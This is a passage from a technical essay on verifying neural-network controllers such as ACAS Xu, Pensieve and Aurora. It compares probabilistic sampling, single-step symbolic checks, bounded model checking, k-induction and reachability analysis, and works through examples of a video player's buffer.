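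Plain sampling can be more precise. For another ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. In a follow-up paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) ran the same network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds. Of these inputs, 99.25% were safe, so the violation rate is about 0.75%, with a standard error below 0.01 percentage points.

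To repair violations, an engineer needs to know where they are. Such a sample does not show this, but the follow-up's own method, ε-ProVe, does. It draws 3,500 inputs from a box and labels the box safe if they all comply with the property and unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise it splits the box and tests each part the same way. For a robot navigation controller with 22 inputs, it found 545 safe boxes that filled 64.72% of the range, compared with a sampling estimate of 67.59%. For the ACAS Xu network, the safe boxes filled 97.47%, compared with an estimate of 99.25%.

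A "safe" box in this sense is weaker than an UNSAT answer, because up to 0.5% of its inputs may violate the property. The paper also guarantees that the boxes contain at least

((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

of the true safe region, where d is the number of inputs and k says how many grid cells wide the safe regions are. For k = 10, this is 64% with two inputs but only 0.7% with 22. The theorem also requires the permitted share of violations per box to be smaller than the volume of one grid cell. At 0.5%, no network with five or more inputs can meet this condition, since the guarantee is useful only if safe regions are at least three cells wide. The evidence for the navigation controller is therefore the close match with sampling.

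*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes RF-ProVe, a successor that takes its boxes from randomised decision trees. A 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares such methods by the share of the unsafe region they locate. On Dubin's rejoin, an aircraft formation task, RF-ProVe located 90% of the unsafe region in 66 seconds and ε-ProVe located 85% in 260 seconds, each with an error of 0.3%. PREMAP, which made no errors, located 79% in 656 seconds. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds, while RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

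All these methods check each input separately by running the network on it. For symbolic properties such as robustness, a single run is not enough. A state x violates robustness if *some* nearby state leads to a very different action, so deciding whether x is a violation takes a point check. With that change, the violation rate can also be estimated for symbolic properties. The robustness score of Chakravarthy and colleagues is then 100% minus an estimated violation rate, with states drawn from recordings instead of uniformly from the whole range.

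### Weighting states by how often they occur

The choice between recorded and uniform states can change the result completely. For example, the three-action controller has a narrow fault between x ≈ 0.7255 and x ≈ 0.7343. With ε = 0.01 and d = 2, every state within 0.01 of the fault violates robustness. These states run from about 0.7155 to 0.7443, so the violation rate by volume is 2.9%.

Suppose that x is measured throughput and that 30% of real measurements fall evenly between 0.70 and 0.75. About 17% of real decisions then occur in violating states. On a slower network where throughput never exceeds 0.60, none do. The symbolic query returns "unsafe" in all of these cases.

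The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues mentions two measures of the remaining risk, the size of the unsafe regions and their probability. The probability is usually more informative for an operator. A symbolic proof over 1.4% of Pensieve's input space could cover most real decisions or hardly any. If each of 19 inputs stayed within the inner 80% of its range 99% of the time, independently of the others, the proof would cover 83% of decisions. If the previous bitrate was 4300 kbps half of the time, which is outside that inner range, the proof would cover less than half of them.

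A frequency-weighted figure, like random tests on recorded traffic, provides little information about other networks or deliberate attacks. It also gives almost no weight to rare states in which a wrong action could be very harmful.

### An experiment that would settle the comparison

The fairest way to compare the two kinds of check is by the share of new, recorded states at which each method has proved the property. Proving the property for states that never occur doesn't raise this share, and fixing an input that is constant in practice doesn't lower it.

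The experiment would need recordings from the deployed controller, divided into two sets. Researchers could use the first to choose where to place point checks and keep the second for scoring. They would have to assign each connection or video entirely to one set, because consecutive states are so similar that a random split would fill the second set with states much like those in the first.

Each method would get the same controller, ε, d, operational range and computing time. The 210 robustness queries for the large CMARS networks could take one solver up to 35 hours, so 35 hours is a reasonable limit. One group of runs would use diffRL. The others would use point checks at states chosen by experts, states from the first set of recordings, and random states.

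A safe box around x₀ does not prove that a new state x inside it is robust, because some neighbours of x may lie outside the box. If x is within ε of x₀, all its neighbours lie within 2ε of x₀. Suppose d is three levels and a check of the larger box, with radius 2ε, proves that no action in it differs from π(x₀) by more than one level. Then the actions at x and its neighbours differ by at most two levels, which the property allows. To prove new states robust, point checks would therefore need twice the perturbation bound and a stricter tolerance. For diffRL, a new state would count as proved if the solvers had ruled out every forbidden jump from the action chosen in that state.

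A separate point check at each of, say, 3,000 new states, with the original ε and d, would show how many are robust. If only 95% were robust, no method could score higher than 95%, so the other scores could be compared with that maximum instead of with 100%.

On the two-layer CMARS network with 30 actions, diffRL would probably give much more coverage than point checks, since it has already cleared at least 28 of the actions. The result for Pensieve over its full ranges is harder to predict. Since 6 of 12 robustness queries were unknown for the larger network, diffRL might prove the property for very few states, and point checks near common states could give more coverage.

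Researchers should also count the distinct forbidden jumps that each method finds, after running the network on both inputs to exclude ties. This would test whether point checks miss the faults that symbolic checks find. On the three-layer CMARS network with 15 actions, where at least 73% of the forbidden pairs are possible, even random point checks might find many of them. The jump from 3 to 29 units, one of only two forbidden jumps on the two-layer network with 30 actions, would be a harder test. Recording how many hours experts spend choosing states, ranges and tolerances for each method would show how much manual work symbolic properties save.

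## Does a proof about single decisions hold for the running system?

A controller works in a loop. Pensieve requests a video segment, and the time the segment takes to arrive changes the buffer level and the measurements Pensieve uses for its next request. A symbolic property covers a single pass through this loop, but whether the video plays without interruptions depends on many passes in a row.

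### Any route to a state, but only one decision

Zangooei and colleagues argue that their proofs apply to a running system. Their three controllers have no internal memory, so the past can influence a decision only through the current input. Pensieve, for example, requests the same bitrate whenever it receives the same 25 numbers as input, whatever happened before. A proof for all inputs in a range therefore covers every decision the controller makes on those inputs.

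The argument is correct under two conditions. First, the network must have no memory. A recurrent network carries hidden values from one step to the next, so the same measurements can lead to different actions. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list the verification of such networks among the field's main open problems.

Second, the system must stay inside the range, and the proof does not show that it does. Pensieve's requests help determine its next input. If the range for the previous bitrate leaves out 4300 kbps, for example, a single request for 4300 kbps puts the next input outside the range the proof covers.

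Small differences can also grow from step to step. Suppose two players are in states that differ by at most 0.01 in every feature, and Pensieve requests 750 kbps for one and 1200 kbps for the other. The robustness property allows this difference of one level. But the previous bitrate is a feature of the next state, and it now differs between the players by 450 kbps, which is about 11% of its range and more than ten times the perturbation bound. The property no longer applies to this pair, so their next requests can differ by any amount. Marzari and colleagues warn that a controller can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound.

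### A buffer that slowly empties

At a bitrate of b and a throughput of c, a four-second segment takes 4b/c seconds to download. As long as playback continues, each download therefore changes the buffer by

4 − 4b/c seconds.

Take two made-up controllers:

- Controller A always requests 1200 kbps.
- Controller B requests 1200 kbps if the buffer holds at least 8 seconds, and 750 kbps otherwise.

Suppose the buffer holds 12 seconds of video and the throughput stays at 1100 kbps. A segment at 1200 kbps takes 4.36 seconds to arrive, so the buffer shrinks by 0.36 seconds. One such request is reasonable with that much video in reserve, but controller A keeps repeating it. After 22 segments only 4 seconds are left, which is less than the next download takes. Playback stops after 100 seconds, and then briefly during every later download.

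Controller B switches to 750 kbps once the buffer falls below 8 seconds. A segment then takes 2.73 seconds to download, so the buffer grows again and playback never stops.

Both controllers satisfy all three of Zangooei and colleagues' properties for Pensieve. Controller A passes because its action never changes, and Controller B passes because its action changes by one level and only rises as the buffer fills. The symbolic checks cannot distinguish the two controllers because the difference shows only over many decisions.

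A requirement on single decisions can also be stricter than the running system needs. Eliyahu and colleagues note that requesting a low bitrate once on a fast connection may not be serious, whereas never returning to a higher one is. A requirement on single decisions would treat both cases as failures.

### Histories that cannot occur

A check over wide ranges normally lets every input vary independently, so its counterexamples may combine measurements that no real player could record. Suppose a solver reports a violation in this state:

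| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Previous bitrate | 1200 kbps |
| Latest throughput | 3000 kbps |
| Latest download time | 8 seconds |

A four-second segment at 1200 kbps contains 4800 kilobits. But a connection that carries 3000 kbps for 8 seconds delivers 24,000 kilobits, five times as much. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, so the counterexample does not show a fault that could occur in use.

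The exact relation is c × t = 4800, where c is the throughput and t the download time. Most solvers do not accept a product of two variables, but a linear condition can exclude this state. If download times lie between 1 and 15 seconds, the curve c = 4800/t runs below the straight line between its two end points. Every consistent pair therefore satisfies

c + 320t ≤ 5120.

For the counterexample, the left side is 3000 + 2560 = 5560, so the new constraint excludes it. The consistent throughput for 8 seconds is 600 kbps, which gives 3160 and remains allowed. Some impossible pairs also remain, such as 2000 kbps with 8 seconds. Splitting the download times into shorter intervals, each with its own line, would exclude more of them but require more queries.

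Zangooei and colleagues recommend this kind of refinement when a counterexample looks uncommon or shows acceptable behaviour. Excluding an impossible state does not weaken the guarantee, but an uncommon state can still occur, and excluding it removes the guarantee in conditions that training may have covered poorly.

Even a constraint that looks like plain arithmetic can exclude states that can occur. Video encoders often use more data for scenes with more movement, so a segment with a nominal bitrate of 1200 kbps might contain 6000 kilobits. If that segment arrives in one second, the left side of the constraint is 6320, and the query excludes this state.

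Allowing segments of up to 6000 kilobits changes the constraint to c + 400t ≤ 6400. This keeps the real state but admits the impossible counterexample again, since 3000 + 3200 = 6200. Adding the constraint c + 80t ≤ 1600 for download times between 5 and 15 seconds excludes the counterexample without removing any segment of up to 6000 kilobits.

Histories can cause a less obvious mistake. After any download, the buffer holds at least the four seconds that have just arrived, and each further download of t seconds changes it by at least 4 − t. After eight downloads in an uninterrupted session, it must therefore hold at least

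32 − (sum of the seven latest download times) seconds.

This constraint rules out a buffer of 4 seconds after eight downloads of one second each. But it would also exclude the start of every video, when the history is not yet full and Eliyahu and colleagues set the missing entries to 0. If the first segment arrives in two seconds, for example, the constraint requires a buffer of 30 seconds, although the player has only 4.

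The solver does not detect such a mistake, because excess constraints only make the query easier to prove safe. An engineer can test the constraints against recorded states, all of which should satisfy them. The engineer can also drop the condition on the actions and use the solver to check whether any pair of inputs satisfies the remaining constraints.

The second test matters for Capacity Utilization, which raises throughput while leaving download times unchanged. If the exact size relation applied to both copies of the network and the segment size stayed the same, throughput could not rise. The property would hold for every network, apart from ties, so the proof would be worthless. To avoid this, the expert can apply the relation only to the first state, or let the download time fall as throughput rises.

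### Searching k steps ahead

Another approach is to describe how one state leads to the next. Eliyahu and colleagues do this in whiRL with a transition relation T, where T(x, x′) means that x′ can follow x. For Aurora, the measurements in x′ must be those in x moved back one place, with the oldest dropped and a new one added. For Pensieve, the previous bitrate in x′ must also match the network's output for x, and the number of remaining segments must fall by one.

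The tool then searches for a failure within k steps, a technique called *bounded model checking*. For a requirement that something bad never happens, the query is

do states x₁, …, xₖ exist such that x₁ is a possible starting state, each state can follow the one before it, and at least one of them is bad?

The whiRL query contains one copy of the network for each step, and each copy's action helps determine the next copy's input. diffRL also uses several copies, but it compares two alternatives at the same moment.

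Each extra step makes the search much harder. Each copy of a network with n ReLU nodes can have any of up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, so t copies have up to

2ⁿ × 2ⁿ × … × 2ⁿ = 2ᵗⁿ

combinations. For Aurora's 48 nodes, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ patterns for one step and 4 × 10¹¹⁵ for eight. The shared history keeps the number of inputs down. Eight separate copies would have 240 inputs, but each step after the first adds only three new measurements, so 51 are enough.

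Running times still rise steeply with the number of steps. One of Eliyahu and colleagues' properties requires Aurora to eventually lower its rate under constant heavy loss. The solver took seconds to check this property for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven and eight. For nine steps it returned no answer within 24 hours. The Pensieve queries took from a few seconds for two steps to about an hour for eight.

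Eight steps may be too few to find an interruption. If controller A starts with a 12-second buffer and a throughput of 1100 kbps, playback first stops during the 23rd download, so an eight-step search would miss it. With a starting buffer of 5 seconds, the search would find the interruption at the third download. The choice of starting states can therefore matter as much as the number of steps.

A requirement that something good *eventually* happens needs a different query. A run violates it if it never reaches a good state, so whiRL searches for a run without good states that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. This doesn't work for Pensieve, where no state can occur twice because the number of remaining segments falls at every step. Eliyahu and colleagues instead search for a fixed number of consecutive steps without a good state.

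The transition relation can also be too permissive. For Aurora, it does not model how a change in sending rate affects the next delay or loss, so a counterexample may contain a step that would not occur in any real network. Bounded search therefore rules out some impossible histories but not all of them.

### Proofs that cover runs of any length

Bounded search can find failures, but it cannot show that a longer run is safe. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extends whiRL to whiRL 2.0, which can prove safety for runs of any length using *k-induction*. The solver first shows that no run reaches a bad state in its first k steps. It then shows that k good states in a row are never followed immediately by a bad one, wherever the sequence starts. Together, these results rule out a first bad state at any later time.

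Controller B is an example with k = 1. Suppose throughput never falls below 750 kbps, and call a state good if playback has not stopped so far and the buffer holds at least 4 seconds when a download begins.

- If the buffer holds between 4 and 8 seconds, the controller requests 750 kbps. The download takes at most 4 seconds, so playback continues and the buffer does not shrink.
- If the buffer holds 8 seconds or more, the controller requests 1200 kbps. The download takes at most 6.4 seconds, so at least 5.6 seconds remain after the new segment arrives.

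In both cases the next state is good too. So if the video starts in a good state, playback never stops, regardless of the video's length, as long as throughput stays above 750 kbps. The same argument fails for controller A. At a throughput of 1100 kbps, its next segment takes 4.36 seconds to arrive, so a 4.1-second buffer empties first and playback stops.

For "eventually" requirements, the solver looks for k consecutive states, none of which is good. If no such sequence exists, a good state occurs in every k steps. If one exists, the tool increases k and tries again, alternating with bounded search in case the requirement is false.

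Amir and colleagues report three proofs of this kind:

| Controller and conditions | Stated result | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, low latency and no packet loss | eventually raises its rate | 2 | a few seconds |
| Aurora, low latency and heavy loss | eventually lowers its rate | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve, slow downloads and a small buffer | does not request the highest bitrate | 1 | about 20 minutes |

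The proof for heavy loss is the clearest advance because it covers runs of any length, while bounded search had not got past nine steps on the same property. It shows that as long as heavy loss lasts, Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five consecutive steps. Aurora could still raise the rate in the other four, so the proof does not guarantee that the rate falls overall.

The first result conflicts with the earlier study, in which Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop where Aurora keeps lowering its rate under excellent conditions. A loop can repeat forever, so k-induction would fail for every k. Amir and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They may have used a different network, or they may have proved only that Aurora eventually *changes* its rate. The second explanation fits their remark that the earlier tool could not verify the property, and their slides list "eventual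 change" and "eventual increase" separately.

The Pensieve proof covers a long stretch of time but only a tiny part of the input space, so it is narrower than its description suggests. According to the paper's appendix, the proof covers 111 cases, in which all eight past downloads take the same time, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. In each case the buffer level, the previous bitrate and the throughputs are fixed, and only the number of remaining segments varies. The proof rules out only the highest bitrate, so Pensieve could still request the second highest on a very slow connection.

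### Finding an invariant

For controller B, the condition "playback has not stopped and the buffer holds at least 4 seconds" is an *invariant*, provided that throughput stays at 750 kbps or more. An invariant holds in every starting state, and no transition can break it. If it also excludes every bad state, it proves the system safe without a search over long sequences. Amir and colleagues note that no general procedure can always find a useful invariant, and they use a partly automatic search instead.

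The first search finds a limit on how far Aurora can lower its rate in one step under excellent conditions. The solver checks whether the output can fall below a given value, and the tool then raises or lowers that value depending on the answer, halving the remaining range each time. The second search looks for a level of packet loss above which Aurora always lowers its rate, up to a maximum the user chooses. Both searches take a few seconds.

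Each of these results bounds a single decision over a range of inputs. The bound becomes an invariant of the running system only if the system cannot leave that range. Even when it can, the bounds can still reveal differences between networks that performed similarly in training. Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Under heavy loss, some versions failed to lower their rate only if the highest recent sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In other versions, failures depended on the absolute level of the ratios.

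### Following all reachable states at once

Engineers who work on cars, aircraft and robots often use *reachability analysis*. They start with a set of possible states, calculate every action the network could take in those states, and pass these actions to a model of the physical system, called the plant. This gives the set of possible next states, and the calculation repeats. Kaulen and colleagues describe CORA, a tool that supports both this analysis and checks of single decisions. Their example is a network that must keep a car at a safe distance for some period.

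The exact sets usually become too complicated, so the tools replace them with simpler, larger ones. The extra states can accumulate, as controller B shows. Suppose throughput varies between 1000 and 1200 kbps and the buffer starts between 7.5 and 8.5 seconds. A download takes 2.5 to 3 seconds at 750 kbps and 4 to 4.8 seconds at 1200 kbps. A crude analysis would combine these into one interval, from 2.5 to 4.8 seconds, and apply it to every buffer level. A better one would treat buffers below and above 8 seconds separately:

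| Downloads completed | Buffer, crude analysis | Buffer, split at 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 to 8.5 s | 7.5 to 8.5 s |
| 1 | 6.7 to 10.0 s | 7.2 to 9.5 s |
| 2 | 5.9 to 11.5 s | 7.2 to 9.5 s |
| 3 | 5.1 to 13.0 s | 7.2 to 9.5 s |
| 4 | 4.3 to 14.5 s | 7.2 to 9.5 s |

After four downloads, the crude analysis can no longer rule out an interruption, because the buffer might hold 4.3 seconds while the next download takes 4.8. This false alarm arises because the analysis combines the longest downloads with the smallest buffers, although controller B never requests 1200 kbps when the buffer is small. With the split, the interval stops growing after one step. Every later state must lie in the same interval, so the interval is an invariant, which proves that playback never stops under these conditions.

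A neural network has many such switches, and where to split isn't known in advance. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods of this kind often had large errors because their sets were too large. Marzari and colleagues add that the errors grow with the number of steps, and that splitting the sets to reduce the errors takes more computing time.

### Where multi-step verification stands in 2026

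Most methods still concern single decisions. Of those Marzari and colleagues compare in their survey, only three cover several steps. One relies on Lyapunov functions, which assign each state a number that must fall as the system runs. Another uses barrier functions, which separate safe states from unsafe ones, much as the invariant does for controller B. If a neural network has learned such a function, someone has to verify that network as well. The third estimates the probability that a run meets its requirement, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof.

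The survey gives running times and coverage for single-decision methods but not for multi-step methods, because the field has no standard benchmarks for them. Physical systems have better benchmarks. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites a 2025 report on neural network controllers from ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems. But a result for a car or an aircraft does not show how well a method would handle a video player, whose next measurements depend on other people's network traffic.

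### When a single-step check is enough

A single-step check is enough when one wrong action counts as a failure. If CMARS jumps from 3 to 29 radio blocks because of a tiny measurement error, the other slices lose capacity immediately. Ruling out this jump for every state in the range also rules it out in every run that stays in the range, so no model of future traffic is necessary.

In another example, Amir and colleagues proved within seconds that, when DeepRM's queue holds five identical jobs, it prefers starting the second job to waiting, whatever the level of resource use. It therefore never waits in this situation, even when the cluster is full. Earlier studies had found individual counterexamples, and this proof over the full range of resource use shows that they were typical.

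A model of the environment is necessary to verify requirements about outcomes that build up over time. For example, a buffer must not run empty, a sending rate must recover after congestion, or an allocation must not swing back and forth. Robustness does not rule out such swings, because consecutive states can differ by much more than the perturbation bound.

A proof can also combine the two kinds of check. The proof for controller B needs only two facts about its decisions: it never requests more than 750 kbps when the buffer is below 8 seconds, and never more than 1200 kbps otherwise. For a neural network, a solver could check each fact with single-step queries over ranges of inputs, using one copy of the network. The buffer arithmetic would then extend the result to runs of any length.

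Pensieve would probably fail the first of these checks, since a higher bitrate makes sense on a fast connection even with a small buffer. An expert could limit the check to states with low measured throughput and allow higher bitrates elsewhere. But the proof would then need an assumption about how far throughput can fall from one segment to the next. Checking the neural network's weights can't establish that assumption, because it concerns the connection.
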